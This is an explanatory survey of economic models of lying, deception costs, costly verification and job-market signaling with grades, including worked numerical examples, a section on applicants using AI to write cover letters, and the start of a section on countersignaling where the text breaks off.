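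Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, ask which of the two an organization should penalize. In one application of their model, a manager reports on her firm and wants investors to value it highly. Accounting rules prescribe what she should report, but they don't measure the firm's value perfectly. She knows the size of the error and investors do not. Her payoff is

P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ | s])²

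Here θ is the firm's value, s is what she knows about it, x is the error in the rules, r is her report and P(r) is the value that investors infer from it. The weight c scales the lying cost, which comes from departing from the rules, and e scales the deception cost, which comes from leaving investors with a valuation that differs from her own.

The following figures come from their equilibrium formulas, assuming that the manager knows the firm's value exactly, that the value and the error in the rules each have a standard deviation of one, and that the error averages zero.

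| Lying cost (c) | Deception cost (e) | Average exaggeration | Investors' remaining uncertainty | Manager's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 38% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 1% | 4.18 |

Without a deception cost, doubling the lying cost halves the manager's exaggeration, but investors learn nothing more because they already subtract the exaggeration they expect. They can't subtract the error in the rules, all of which the manager passes on.

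A deception cost gives her a reason to correct for that error, so investors learn more. They then respond more strongly to her report, which tempts her to exaggerate more. If the lying cost rises as well, she follows the rules more closely, including their errors, and investors learn less. In Kartik's model, the sender becomes more informative as lying costs rise, but Kartik assumes that a literally true claim states the type exactly.

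In the last row of the table, a very small lying cost makes the report almost fully informative. The manager exaggerates by nine standard deviations and incurs a large cost for doing so. As the lying cost approaches zero, her exaggeration and total costs grow without limit. With no lying cost, the report conveys nothing in the type of equilibrium Bertomeu and Cheynel study, where reports and beliefs are linear. They warn against taking this limit literally and expect that a sender in this position would refuse to report if she could. The limit also requires a scale with no top, whereas Kartik's scale has one.

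They recommend that organizations wanting nearly full information at a tolerable cost to the sender penalize deception heavily and tolerate some literal untruths. Adding an extra penalty for statements that are both false and misleading can make the sender's cost very small. American securities law already uses both standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a material misstatement without showing that any investor relied on it, while damages at trial usually depend on the losses it caused. Penalties for deception are harder to administer because a court must determine what investors believed as well as whether the statement was true.

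## Partly shared interests and receivers who pay to check

A buyer who catches a seller lying will think differently of her goods, and this may keep her honest even without a fine if she has something to lose. How much she has to lose depends on how far her interests overlap with the buyer's and on whether he bothers to check.

### A sender who shares some of the receiver's aims

Balbuzanov finds that a sender who shares some of the receiver's interests may reveal everything, even if the detector exposes fewer than half of all lies. A small example, not taken from Balbuzanov, shows how this can happen.

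A shop assistant knows how much a customer ought to spend on headphones, from 0 to 100. She earns commission, so she wants him to spend 20 more than that, but not much more, because a customer who badly overspends won't come back. Each player's loss is the squared difference between the amount he spends and the amount that player wants. The detector exposes a false claim with probability p and never flags a true one.

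If the customer expects honesty, he spends whatever amount she names, and being honest gives her a loss of 20² = 400. Without a detector, she would add 20 to every figure.

Suppose that the detector exposes 20% of lies and that the customer spends nothing if it exposes a claim of 50. The assistant most tempted to lie by claiming 50 ought to say 20 and wants him to spend 40. If the lie goes undetected, he spends 10 more than she wants. If the detector exposes it, he spends 40 less. Her expected loss is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,600 = 400, so she does no better by lying than by telling the truth.

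The customer must punish false low claims in the opposite way, by spending too much. If the detector exposes a claim of 20 as false, she spends 100, far more than she wants. Spending nothing would not punish an assistant who should have said 0, because honesty would have led to the same result.

These responses depend on off-path beliefs, because the customer never expects to catch a lie. This makes the equilibrium fragile. If he took an exposed claim of 50 to be a modest exaggeration of a true 30, he would spend 30. An assistant who ought to say 30 would then cut her expected loss from 400 to 80 by claiming 50.

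Let b be the assistant's bias as a share of the scale, which is 0.2 here. For detectors that expose up to half of all lies, truth-telling is an equilibrium in this example when

p(1 − p) ≥ 4b²

The full range of imperfect detectors that allow it is as follows.

| Bias | Share of lies the detector exposes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% to 98% |
| 15 | 10% to 95% |
| 20 | 20% to 87% |
| 25 | 50% only |
| Above 25 | none |

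A very good detector fails because some assistants would want it to catch them. Suppose it exposes 95% of lies. The customer still has to spend 100 when it exposes a claim of 20 as a lie, to deter an assistant who should say 0 from making that claim. But an assistant who should say 80 would like him to spend 100. If she claims 20, he does so 95% of the time, and her expected loss falls from 400 to 320.

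Balbuzanov finds the same pattern when messages must be precise. Truth-telling is possible with a perfect detector and with some intermediate ones, but not with detectors whose accuracy falls between the two. The best result available to the receiver can therefore get worse as detection improves.

Vague messages remove this problem, and every sufficiently good detector then allows full revelation. In the example, an assistant who ought to say 20 could say "either 20, or more than 60 but less than 100", and the customer would understand this as 20. An assistant who ought to say 80 can no longer use this statement to get caught, because it is true in her case.

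None of this helps if the sender always wants the receiver to pay more. Min and Ederer note that a fully revealing equilibrium never exists in their setting, because the players share no interests. A seller of worthless headphones loses nothing by lying, whereas the shop assistant is worse off if the customer spends too much.

### When the receiver has to pay for the evidence

*Cheap Talk and Lie Detection*, by Hitoshi Sadakane and Terry Tam, drops the assumptions of a shared interest and a free detector. The seller wants the highest possible price. After hearing her claim, the buyer can pay a known cost c to learn whether it is true, but the check doesn't reveal the actual quality. He then pays what he expects the headphones to be worth, and his loss is the square of his error.

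Suppose a share w of the sellers who make a claim are lying, and the honest ones have headphones worth d more on average than the liars do. A check is then worth

w(1 − w)d²

to the buyer. This is largest when half of them are lying, so a check can't be worth its cost unless d is at least 2√c.

If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the equilibrium that is best for the buyer divides sellers into three groups. Sellers at the top state their exact quality, and those at the bottom mimic them, with the worst claiming 100. The buyer checks these precise claims at random. Sellers in the middle make a vague but true claim, such as "between 5 and 25", which he never checks. This middle group spans exactly 2√c, so its members are too similar for checks to be worthwhile.

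The following figures come from solving Sadakane and Tam's equations. A cost of 100 means that a check costs the buyer as much as he would pay to avoid an error of 10.

| Cost of a check | Sellers who lie | Sellers who are vague | Sellers who state their quality | Buyer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 5.7% | 80% | 14.3% | 747 |
| 900 | 7.8% | 60% | 32.2% | 540 |
| 400 | 7.4% | 40% | 52.6% | 293 |
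| 100 | 4.7% | 20% | 75.3% | 87 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 2% | 97.4% | 1 |

Without checks, the buyer would learn nothing and lose 833 on average.

When a check costs 100, only about 1% of the sellers who claim 100 are lying, yet the buyer checks 85% of these claims if sellers care only about the average price. He has to check often because a successful lie pays so well. About half of the claims just above 25 are false, but he hardly ever checks them. A seller who gets away with such a lie receives barely more than she would for the vague claim, so a small chance of a check is enough to deter her.

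The buyer is indifferent about checking any of the precise claims, so the information he buys is worth exactly what he pays for it. He gains because the threat of a check deters some sellers from exaggerating. A seller with headphones worth 20 could claim 60, but if he caught her, he would take her for one of the worst sellers and pay less than 5. If a check also revealed the true quality, he would pay her 20 after catching her, so she would lose nothing by exaggerating. He would then have to check every claim, and his loss would be 100 instead of 87.

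Checks can also be useless when the buyer already expects high quality. A seller gains from lying only if the buyer thinks her headphones are better than average when he doesn't check. If the average is already very high, he will think so only if there are so few liars that checking isn't worth the cost. Sadakane and Tam show that checks occur in some equilibrium only if c is below 2,500 on this scale and average quality is below 50 + √(2,500 − c). For example, if a check costs 1,600, average quality must be below 80.

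When quality is unevenly spread, checking a vague claim may help the buyer. In one of Sadakane and Tam's examples, 80% of products are worth 0, 10% are worth 80 and 10% are worth 100, and a check costs 2,025. The buyer would never pay to separate a product worth 80 from a worthless one. But if the two better kinds share the claim "80 or 100", their average is 90, which is just enough to make a check worthwhile. The buyer's expected loss falls from about 850 to 830. Sadakane and Tam suggest that a market full of poor products may therefore benefit from a quality standard broad enough to include some middling ones.

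### When only the buyer knows what a check costs

In *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, Shaver (2025) assumes that only the receiver knows the cost of checking the sender's claim. For example, a politician who makes a false claim doesn't know whether a given voter has a fact-check at hand or would have to search for hours.

Whenever claims influence the receiver in this model, senders above some threshold tell the truth and those below it mimic them. Apart from a borderline case, every claim that senders use is sometimes false, and the receiver sometimes checks it. Unlike Sadakane and Tam's model, Shaver's has no safe vague claim in the middle, because it makes a different assumption about off-path beliefs. Shaver's receiver believes any claim that he didn't expect, so a middling seller could leave the vague group, state her exact quality and get the full price for it. In Sadakane and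 Tam's model, he can assume the worst about such a seller, which keeps her in the group.

Shaver separates two effects of the power to check:

- The *informational effect* is the amount by which a check is expected to reduce the variance of the receiver's belief.
- The *deterrence effect* is that some middling senders tell the truth because, if caught lying, they would pass for the worst type.

Shaver proves that more deterrence can leave checks with more to reveal. One example is a market with equal numbers of headphones worth 0, 45 and 100, where the buyer's cost of a check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20,000. It has two equilibria. In one, sellers of the two worse kinds both claim 100. In the other, sellers of headphones worth 45 are honest, while sellers of worthless ones claim 100 about 98% of the time and 45 otherwise.

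The average informational effect is 1,335 in the first equilibrium and 1,664 in the second, where there is deterrence. The buyer checks 6.7% of claims in the first and 8.3% in the second. In the second equilibrium, the best and worst sellers claim 100 in nearly equal numbers, and the buyer can find out which he is facing by checking. In the first, even after he exposes a lie, he doesn't know whether the headphones are worth 0 or 45.

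When the cost of checking is private, the buyer can also profit from the checks. He checks only when the cost is low, so on average the checks are worth more than he pays for them. In Sadakane and Tam's model, where the cost is known, the checks are worth only what he pays.

### Why cheap checks leave some lies

A buyer who expects only true claims has no reason to pay for a check, however little it costs. But if he never checks, sellers can lie safely, and their claims stop being true. So complete honesty can't last when the buyer decides whether to check after hearing the claim. The shop assistant in the first example could be completely honest because her customer's detector ran by itself. If he had to pay a penny to switch it on, he would leave it off, and she would start to exaggerate.

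How many lies remain depends on the model. When quality is spread evenly, the share of sellers who lie rises at first as checks get cheaper, then falls toward zero. It rises because cheaper checks break up the large vague group, and some of its worst members turn to lying. In Min and Ederer's model, lying also increases as detection improves, but there the persuader lies more to cancel the effect of better detection.

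In Shaver's model with three qualities, sellers of worthless headphones keep lying even when checks cost almost nothing. The buyer nearly always catches them, but they wouldn't earn anything by being honest either. Their lies do the buyer little harm, and without them he would have no reason to check the middling sellers, the ones he can deter.

Someone who could promise to check regardless would avoid this circular problem. Sadakane and Tam describe a model by Levkun in which a separate fact-checker commits to a policy in advance. If checks are cheap enough, the best policy is to detect every lie.

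### Why the number of checks is a poor measure

Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, show that when checking becomes cheaper, receivers can check more often and still end up worse informed. Frequent use of a fact-checking service therefore does not necessarily mean that the service leaves people better informed.

Their sender commits to a rule for releasing public information, as Min and Ederer's does, but she also pays for the information, and pays more the more informative it is. Each receiver sees the public news and can then pay a private cost to learn the truth with certainty. Suppose a firm launches a product that has a 25% chance of being good. Each shopper buys if he thinks this chance is at least 50%, and a wrong decision costs him 1. The cost of a check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, and this maximum falls from 0.71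 to 0.50. The firm's cost of information is 2.4 times the variance of the beliefs it creates.

| | Expensive checks | Cheap checks |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm publishes | a test that exposes two-thirds of bad products | nothing |
| Shoppers who check | 35% | 50% |
| Shoppers who end up certain | 85% | 50% |
| Right decisions | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Average spending on checks | 0.088 | 0.063 |
| Shopper's average loss, including checks | 0.163 | 0.188 |

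With expensive checks, the firm's test rules out half of all products, and those that pass are as likely to be good as bad. That is just enough to persuade a shopper, and 30% of shoppers buy such a product without checking. With cheap checks, everyone would check a product that passed, so passing the test would no longer be enough to persuade anyone to buy. The firm would sell to 25% of shoppers on average and pay 0.15 for the test, which leaves 0.10. If it publishes nothing, it sells to the 12.5% of shoppers who check and find that the product is good, and it keeps the full 0.125.

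Shoppers now check more often and spend less on checks, but they have lost the free public test, which was worth more to them than the saving. The firm's payoff also falls, from 0.175 to 0.125. The result depends on the firm's costs and the prior, and Lukyanov and Safaryan also find cases in which cheaper checks benefit the sender. A shopper who would otherwise refuse to buy may check and find that the product is good, which saves the firm the cost of persuading him.

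Receivers can also do better while checking less. Suppose there are two shoppers, and each automatically learns whatever the other finds out. If the firm still publishes nothing, each shopper checks only 33% of the time instead of 50%, because he may learn the answer from the other, but his average loss falls from 0.188 to 0.139. Lukyanov and Safaryan conclude that to evaluate a way of checking, we need to know what the sender stops disclosing, what receivers finally learn and what they spend to learn it.

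### An experiment with claims that can be partly checked

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) tests how people behave when the receiver can see only part of the truth. In its laboratory games, the sender knows two numbers, each from 1 to 9, with all 81 combinations equally likely. Her type is good if the numbers add up to at least a threshold, which was 11 in some sessions (making 44% of types good) and 9 in others (65%). She makes a claim about both numbers, and the receiver accepts or rejects her. She always wants him to accept, while he wants to accept only good types.

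They compared three versions of the game. In the first, the receiver sees only the claim. In the second, he picks one of the two numbers and sees its true value. In the third, the sender picks which number he sees.

Standard theory predicts that the sender's claim is uninformative in the first version, so the receiver acts on the prior alone. When the receiver chooses which number to see, every equilibrium gives him a higher payoff than this, since he could always ignore the claim and look at one number at random. When the sender chooses, the worst equilibrium for the receiver is no better than having no evidence, but the best one gives him the same payoff as the best equilibrium of the second version.

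With a threshold of 11, a receiver who rejected everyone would be right for 45 of the 81 combinations. If he saw the higher number and followed the simple rule of accepting whenever it was at least 7, he would be right for 66.

Without evidence, most senders claimed to be good, but some bad types admitted the truth, which theory doesn't predict. Receivers could have gained from this honesty by rejecting everyone who admitted to being bad and otherwise following the prior. They didn't do so consistently and earned close to the equilibrium payoff.

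Receivers earned significantly more with evidence, and who chose which number was revealed made no significant difference. This matches the prediction for the most informative equilibria, but players reached that result differently in the two versions. When senders chose, they almost always showed the higher number, and receivers mainly considered whether it was high enough. When receivers chose, they checked the lower of the two claimed numbers about a third of the time, rather like auditors making random inspections, and mainly considered whether the number matched the claim.

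Burdea and colleagues find that receivers who could choose which claim to check would have done better to check the higher one every time, then accept a sender who claimed to be good if the checked number was true and high enough. The theory behind this rule assumes that the receiver commits to it in advance, but the rule was also close to the best reply to what senders actually did. Dishonest senders can't easily exploit it, and it rewards honest ones.

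The evidence in the experiment was free, so the results can't show whether people would keep checking if they had to pay. The evidence also revealed part of the sender's type, not just whether her claim was true. In a test of Sadakane and Tam's deterrence effect, receivers would pay for each check and learn only whether the sender had lied.

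## Job applicants with a costly degree and a noisy grade

Most of the senders so far could say anything without effort, but a student who gets a degree to impress employers spends years and effort on it. Employers usually also see her grades, which depend only on her type. If the grades are accurate enough, she gets less schooling, and employers may end up knowing less about her than if they saw no grades.

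### Spence's job market

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes two groups of workers, with productivities of 1 and 2. An education of level y costs the first group y and the second y/2, and it doesn't make anyone more productive. Employers can't observe productivity before they hire, so they pay each worker the productivity they expect from someone with that level of education.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level y* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker stays out of school if 2 − y* is below 1, and a more productive one goes if 2 − y*/2 is above 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, so there are infinitely many separating equilibria. Raising y* further above 1 increases the more productive workers' education costs without giving employers any more information.

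Spence shows that two identical groups can end up with very different outcomes. If employers expect productive men to reach education level 1.1 and productive women to reach 1.9, both expectations are self-confirming. After the cost of education, a productive man keeps 1.45 and a productive woman 1.05. There are also pooling equilibria, and in some of them employers insist on a degree that everyone gets, so they learn nothing from it about who is productive.

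The rest of this section mostly uses slightly different numbers. Productivity is 0 for low types and 1 for high types. A unit of schooling costs a low type 1 and a high type 0.6, and 30% of applicants are high types. One unit is the least schooling that separates the types, because a low type who got that much would spend her whole wage on it. A high type who gets one unit keeps 0.4. If nobody went to school, employers would pay everyone 0.3.

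Spence points out that the proportions of the two groups, and so the 30% here, have no effect on the separating equilibrium, because a low type's incentive to imitate a high type depends only on the wage and her own costs. If 99.9% of applicants were high types, each would still spend 0.6 on education to show that she was not a low type, even though employers would pay 0.999 to an applicant they knew nothing about. If there were no low types at all, high types would spend nothing on education.

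### Why the standard refinement selects separation

Nobody going to school is also an equilibrium, and would be a more natural one with so few low types, but it fails a refinement called D1, which is stricter than the intuitive criterion. Under D1, as Weksler and Zik (2022) explain in *Informative tests in signaling environments*, the receiver responds to an unexpected message by working out, for each type, which of his possible beliefs would make that type better off than in equilibrium. If one type's set of beliefs lies strictly inside another's, he rules out the type with the smaller set.

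Suppose there is no grade and nobody goes to school except one applicant, who gets 0.01 units of schooling. This costs her 0.01 if she is a low type and 0.006 if she is a high type. A low type gains if employers now think she is more than 31% likely to be a high type, while a high type gains if they think it is more than 30.6% likely. Under D1, employers must therefore be certain that she is a high type, and they pay her 1. Every applicant would then want 0.01 units of schooling, so the outcome in which nobody goes to school fails D1.

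The same argument rules out pooling at any level of schooling, whatever the prior. D1 also rejects separation with more than one unit, because an applicant could get slightly less schooling, but still more than a low type would ever find worthwhile, and employers would have no reason to think the applicant was a low type. This leaves only the least costly separation, in which high types get one unit.

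### Why a grade undoes separation

In *Market signaling with grades*, Daley and Green (2014) let employers see a noisy grade as well as the costly signal. Suppose 80% of high types and 20% of low types get an A, and the rest get a B. Employers update their beliefs about an applicant based on schooling, then on the grade, and pay what they expect the applicant to be worth.

If nobody goes to school, an A raises the probability that an applicant is a high type from 30% to 63%, and a B lowers it to 10%. The expected payoff is then about 0.52 for a high type and about 0.20 for a low type, whereas both would get 0.30 without the grade. Separation gives the high type 0.4, so the grade makes her prefer pooling with no schooling to separation.

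Separation is still a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. An applicant with a full unit of schooling has already proved her type, so employers ignore her grade. But separation no longer survives D1. Suppose an applicant has 0.99 units instead of one, and employers are not quite sure what to make of it. Write f_H(g) and f_L(g) for the probabilities of grade g for each type. If their belief that she is a high type slips from 1 to 1 − ε, where ε is small, their belief after grade g slips by about ε × f_L(g)/f_H(g). On average this lowers the expected wage

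- of a high type by ε × Σ f_H(g) × f_L(g)/f_H(g) = ε
- of a low type by ε × Σ f_L(g)²/f_H(g) = ε × (0.2²/0.8 + 0.8²/0.2) = 3.25ε

The doubt hurts a low type more because she will probably get a B, which makes the doubt much worse, while a high type will probably get an A, which removes most of it.

The missing 0.01 of schooling saves a high type 0.006, so she gains if employers are still at least 99.4% sure of her. It saves a low type 0.01, but she gains only if they are at least 99.7% sure. The high type is tempted under more beliefs, so D1 tells employers to be certain that they are looking at a high type. She then gets the full wage for less schooling and keeps 0.406 instead of 0.4, so she deviates. With marginal costs c_L and c_H, this happens whenever

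Σ f_L(g)²/f_H(g) > c_L/c_H

Here the left side is 3.25 and the right side is 1.67.

This inequality comes from considering small cuts in schooling in the two-type example. Daley and Green give a necessary and sufficient condition for grades to change the predictions substantively. They describe it loosely as the grade being "sufficiently informative relative to the dispersion" of marginal signaling costs across types, and the inequality here compares the same two things. In the example, a grade has to be right more than about 69% of the time to undo separation. If schooling cost a high type only 0.3 per unit, even the 80% grade would not be enough.

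### What replaces separation

The grade has the opposite effect when employers think an applicant is unlikely to be a high type. If they put the probability at 30%, an extra 0.01 of schooling is worthwhile for a high type if it raises that probability by at least 0.6 percentage points, while a low type needs a rise of 1.8 points. More schooling therefore still points to a high type. When employers are nearly certain that the applicant is a high type, a high type needs a rise of 0.6 points and a low type only 0.3, so less schooling points to a high type. Both types need the same rise, about 1.1 points, when the probability is 68%.

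In *Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences*, Chen, Ishida and Suen (2020) describe this as a failure of the single-crossing property, the standard assumption that higher types are always more willing to signal in exchange for a better reputation. When employers also see a grade, high types have less reason to signal because the grade will partly reveal their type anyway.

Any level of schooling that both types choose must therefore leave employers 68% sure that an applicant is a high type. If they were less sure, an applicant could convince them that she was a high type by getting slightly more schooling, and if they were more sure, by getting slightly less. The one exception is when both types get no schooling. Employers can then be more than 68% sure, because applicants can't get less schooling.

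With a prior of 30%, some low types have to stay out of the pool to bring its share of high types up to 68%. Out of 100 applicants, the 30 high types and 14 of the low types get 0.46 units of schooling. The other 56 low types get no schooling and earn nothing. The low types in the pool do no better, because their expected wage of 0.46 equals the cost of their schooling.

For other costs and grades, let V_H(μ) and V_L(μ) be the wages that the two types expect when employers start from the belief μ. The shared belief is the μ that maximizes V_H(μ)/c_H − V_L(μ)/c_L, and the amount of schooling is V_L(μ)/c_L at that belief. Weksler and Zik restate Daley and Green's result for the case where both types have the same costs.

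If the prior probability of a high type is above 68%, all the low types can choose the same schooling as the high types and employers will still be more than 68% sure that an applicant with that schooling is a high type. Under D1, schooling then falls to zero. Daley and Green likewise find full pooling when the prior probability of a high type is high enough, and partial pooling otherwise.

| Prior for a high type | High types' schooling | Low types who match it | High type's payoff | Low type's payoff |
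|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 5% | 0.51 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 20% | 0.51 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.46 | 70% | 0.51 | 0 |
| 70% | none | all | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 90% | none | all | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 99% | none | all | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Without a grade, every row would show one unit of schooling and payoffs of 0.40 and 0. With a grade, high types get no schooling once employers start out confident enough that an applicant is a high type. As this prior belief approaches certainty, the outcome approaches the one that would occur if employers knew everyone's type. Daley and Green present this as the solution to a long-standing paradox in the signaling literature.

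A Kellogg Insight article gives Green's example of car warranties. Reviewers rated recent Honda and Hyundai models about equally reliable, but Hyundai, which had the weaker reputation, offered the better warranty. In the older theory, a firm's reputation would not affect how much it spent on signaling. This comparison is a weak test, though, because the two firms may differ in many other ways.

The prediction for low priors relies heavily on D1. With a prior of 30%, high types get 0.51 and low types get nothing, but if both types pooled at no schooling, they would get 0.52 and 0.20. Both types would prefer the pool, and it narrowly survives the intuitive criterion, because an applicant would need about 0.8 units of schooling to rule out that she was a low type, and that much schooling would leave a high type very slightly worse off than in the pool. D1 rejects the pool because it makes employers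 treat even a tiny amount of schooling as proof that an applicant is a high type, which real employers may not do.

### Better grades can mean less information

The table below shows how the outcome changes as the grade becomes more accurate, with the prior fixed at 30%. The last column gives the share of the employers' original uncertainty, measured by variance, that remains after they see both schooling and grade.

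| Grade is right | High types' schooling | Low types who match it | High type's payoff | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | none | 0.40 | 0% |
| 70% | 0.90 | 3% | 0.40 | 8% |
| 80% | 0.46 | 20% | 0.51 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.22 | 29% | 0.72 | 21% |
| 95% | 0.11 | 31% | 0.85 | 12% |

High types gain from more accurate grades, but employers know less with an 80% grade than with a 60% one. With the 60% grade, high and low types still choose different levels of schooling, so employers can tell them apart. Knowing less doesn't reduce employers' expected profit in the example, because competition makes them pay exactly what they expect an applicant to be worth. It would matter to an employer who had to match people to different jobs.

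The same trade-off appears in finance, where the owner of an asset can signal its quality by keeping part of it. *Security Design with Ratings* (Daley, Green and Vanasco, 2020) finds that informative ratings make issuers rely less on this inefficient signal, which makes the market more liquid but prices less informative. The Kellogg Insight article applies the idea to business schools that hide grades from recruiters, where Green expects students to spend more on other ways of showing their ability.

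Weksler and Zik ask which test a receiver should choose if he wants to learn as much as possible. In their model the signal costs both types the same, as when a firm gives money to charity or a candidate accepts a low starting wage. Spence had concluded that education could never be informative if it cost both types the same. It can be informative if employers also see a grade, because a high type expects better grades and so may gain more than a low type from the same improvement in employers' beliefs.

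The receiver can learn more when the test is less informative. Suppose all high types and 80% of low types pass a test, so anyone who fails is a low type. In the D1 equilibrium, high types spend 0.8 on the signal, low types spend nothing, and employers learn everyone's type. If the examiners then add a distinction, which half of the high types and none of the low types receive, the test becomes strictly more informative, but nobody spends anything on the signal. With 30% high types, 71 of every 100 applicants pass without distinction, and employers know only that 21% of these are high types.

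The distinction has this effect because a plain pass is now the only grade after which employers' earlier beliefs about an applicant still matter. Low types are more likely to get a plain pass, so they would gain more than high types from a better reputation before the grade is seen. High types therefore can't set themselves apart by getting the costly degree.

Weksler and Zik suggest that this may help explain grade inflation. When nearly everyone gets an A or a B, a low mark is far more informative than a high one, and tests of that kind encourage high types to signal. But their receiver doesn't count the sender's signaling cost. In the example, high types end up with 0.2 under the simpler test and about 0.61 under the one with a distinction.

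### Employers who differ in expertise

Daley and Green assume that all employers see the same grade. In Kurlat and Scheuer's *Signaling to Experts* (2020), each firm forms its own judgment of an applicant, perhaps from an interview or a referral, and some firms judge better than others. Each firm can hire only one worker, so the firms that judge best can't hire everyone.

They first consider firms that never reject a high type but sometimes accept a low one. Some high types then skip school, and expert firms hire them for less than they are worth. In the earlier example, a high type keeps 0.4 if she separates, so she will take a job without schooling at a wage of 0.4. A firm paying this wage breaks even if 40% of the uneducated applicants it accepts are high types. Suppose 30 of 100 workers are high types, and ignore how other firms' hiring changes the pool. If all 30 skip school, the firm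 must be able to reject at least 25 of the 70 low types. If only 10 skip school, it must be able to reject at least 55.

When more high types skip school, more firms are expert enough to hire them, which makes it easier for others to skip school. There may therefore be several equilibria. Full separation is always one of them, since expertise is useless if there are no uneducated high types to find. Kurlat and Scheuer call full separation an extreme coordination failure, and everyone prefers the equilibria with less schooling.

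In their model, unlike in Spence's, the cost of schooling also affects how many high types go to school. If schooling cost a high type 0.8 per unit instead of 0.6, she would accept a wage of 0.2 to avoid it. Less expert firms could then afford to hire uneducated workers, so fewer high types would go to school. In Spence's model, all high types would still get one unit of schooling.

When firms make the opposite mistake and overlook some high types, whether a high type goes to school depends on how easy she is to recognize. Those whom most firms recognize skip school and earn their full productivity. Others are equally productive and also skip school, but they earn less because some of the firms that hire them can't tell them from low types. The hardest to recognize go to school.

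Firms may invest too much or too little in expertise. In the 2017 version of the paper, Kurlat and Scheuer divide the social value of a small improvement in expertise by its value to the firm. This ratio equals c_H/c_L times an elasticity, which measures how strongly the share of high types who skip school responds to demand for workers. If c_H is 0.6 and c_L is 1, firms invest too little when the elasticity is above 1.67 and too much when it is below.

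### Waiting for the grade

Students in these models choose their schooling once and don't revise it, but in practice an employer can make an offer halfway through the course. *Dynamic signaling and market breakdown* (Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2005) studies a seller who receives private offers over time and knows when a public grade will arrive. The seller may be a student selling her labor or the owner of a company that is about to announce its earnings. If the grade is noisy, trade stops some time before it arrives.

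Suppose a student is worth either 10 or 14 to employers, with a 30% chance of 14. Her final exam is a year away, waiting for it costs her 1 whatever her type, and the grade is right 80% of the time. Kremer and Skrzypacz's formulas imply that about 17 of every 100 students accept an offer in the first six weeks. The other 83 wait for the grade, and a third of them are worth 14.

Nobody trades just before the exam, because any offer a student would accept loses the employer money. By then, a student loses almost nothing by waiting for the grade. A low type expects the grade to bring her 10.89, which is more than she is worth, because she may get a good grade by luck. A high type expects 12.22. An offer that only low types accept must be at least 10.89, so the employer overpays. An offer that high types accept must be at least 12.22, and low types will take it too, but the average student still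 waiting is worth only 11.33.

Without a grade, employers would hire everyone at the start for 11.20, their average value. With a grade, a high type ends up with 11.22 after the cost of waiting, and a low type with 10. The grade gains each high type only 0.02, costs each low type 1.20, and keeps most students out of work for a year.

If the grade reveals the type exactly, trade continues until the last moment, but prices jump when the grade arrives. Suppose the students still waiting have values spread evenly from 10 to 20. They will earn 15 on average after the exam. If an employer offered 15 the day before, those worth more would refuse, and the rest would be worth only 12.5 on average. Offers before the exam therefore can't exceed 12.5.

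These results depend on the assumption that offers can't vary with the grade. That makes sense if a student has to leave school to take the job, because the student then never gets a grade. If a contract can depend on the grade, as a warranty can depend on a product's later performance, Kremer and Skrzypacz expect everyone to trade immediately.

### Written applications and AI

In the models above, evidence changes how much a high type needs to signal, while AI can change how hard the signal is to fake. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) studies applicants who can buy AI help with something like a cover letter. Employers see the letter but not how the applicant produced it.

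Suppose writing a letter by hand costs a low type 1 per unit of quality and a high type 0.6. An AI subscription costs 0.5, and usage charges and editing then add 0.20 per unit for a low type and 0.15 for a high type. A low type saves more per unit by using AI, so she subscribes if she wants a quality above 0.625, while a high type writes by hand up to about 1.1. Between those levels, improving the letter further costs a low type less than a high type, so a slight improvement is no longer evidence of high ability.

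Separation would require a letter quality of 2.5 here, and the separating equilibrium fails the D1 criterion. In the equilibrium that replaces it, all the high types write letters of quality 0.625 by hand, and 26% of the low types use AI to write letters of the same quality. A high type's net payoff is 0.25, down from 0.40 before AI.

Vaccari then adds a second signal that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Unlike with a grade, the applicant chooses the trial and bears its cost. The trial restores information because high types have a larger cost advantage in it than in the letter. The results below assume that the trial costs a high type 40% of what it costs a low type, the employer limits its length, the prior is 30%, and AI prices stay fixed.

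| Longest trial (cost to a low type) | Low types who match high types | High type's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | 26% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | none | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | none | 0.60 |

A short trial reduces imitation but doesn't end it. In this example, full separation returns at about 0.375, though that figure depends on the AI provider's prices. Vaccari finds that separation is guaranteed for every technology and set of prices only when a low type can lose as much from the trial as she would gain by passing for a high type.

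Longer trials can leave employers knowing less, because the provider may change whom it sells to. The provider may have been selling to high types, with letters and trials together revealing everyone's ability. When employers extend the trial, the provider may earn more by selling to low types and helping them blend in.

Competition among providers has a different drawback, because it makes imitation so cheap that high types must do much more to stand out. If several providers offer the same technology, the subscription fee falls to zero, the usage charge falls to the cost of supply, and applications again reveal everyone's type. If the usage charge in the example is already at cost and there is no trial, high types need letters of quality 5 instead of 1, and they keep 0.25 instead of the 0.40 they had before AI.

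Vaccari cites two 2025 studies that found that written applications have become less informative. One of them also found that employers were giving more attention to work histories, which are harder to produce with AI.

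## Countersignalling: why the best types may stay silent

A high type who expects a good grade may get less schooling to save its cost, but in the two-type job market she never gets less than a low type. Adding a middle type can change this order. In *Too cool for school?*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) show that middling senders may signal while the best and the worst stay silent. They call the best types' silence countersignaling. In one of their examples, mediocre students answer a teacher's easy questions, but the best students find it embarrassing to do so.

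### An applicant who doesn't mention her grades

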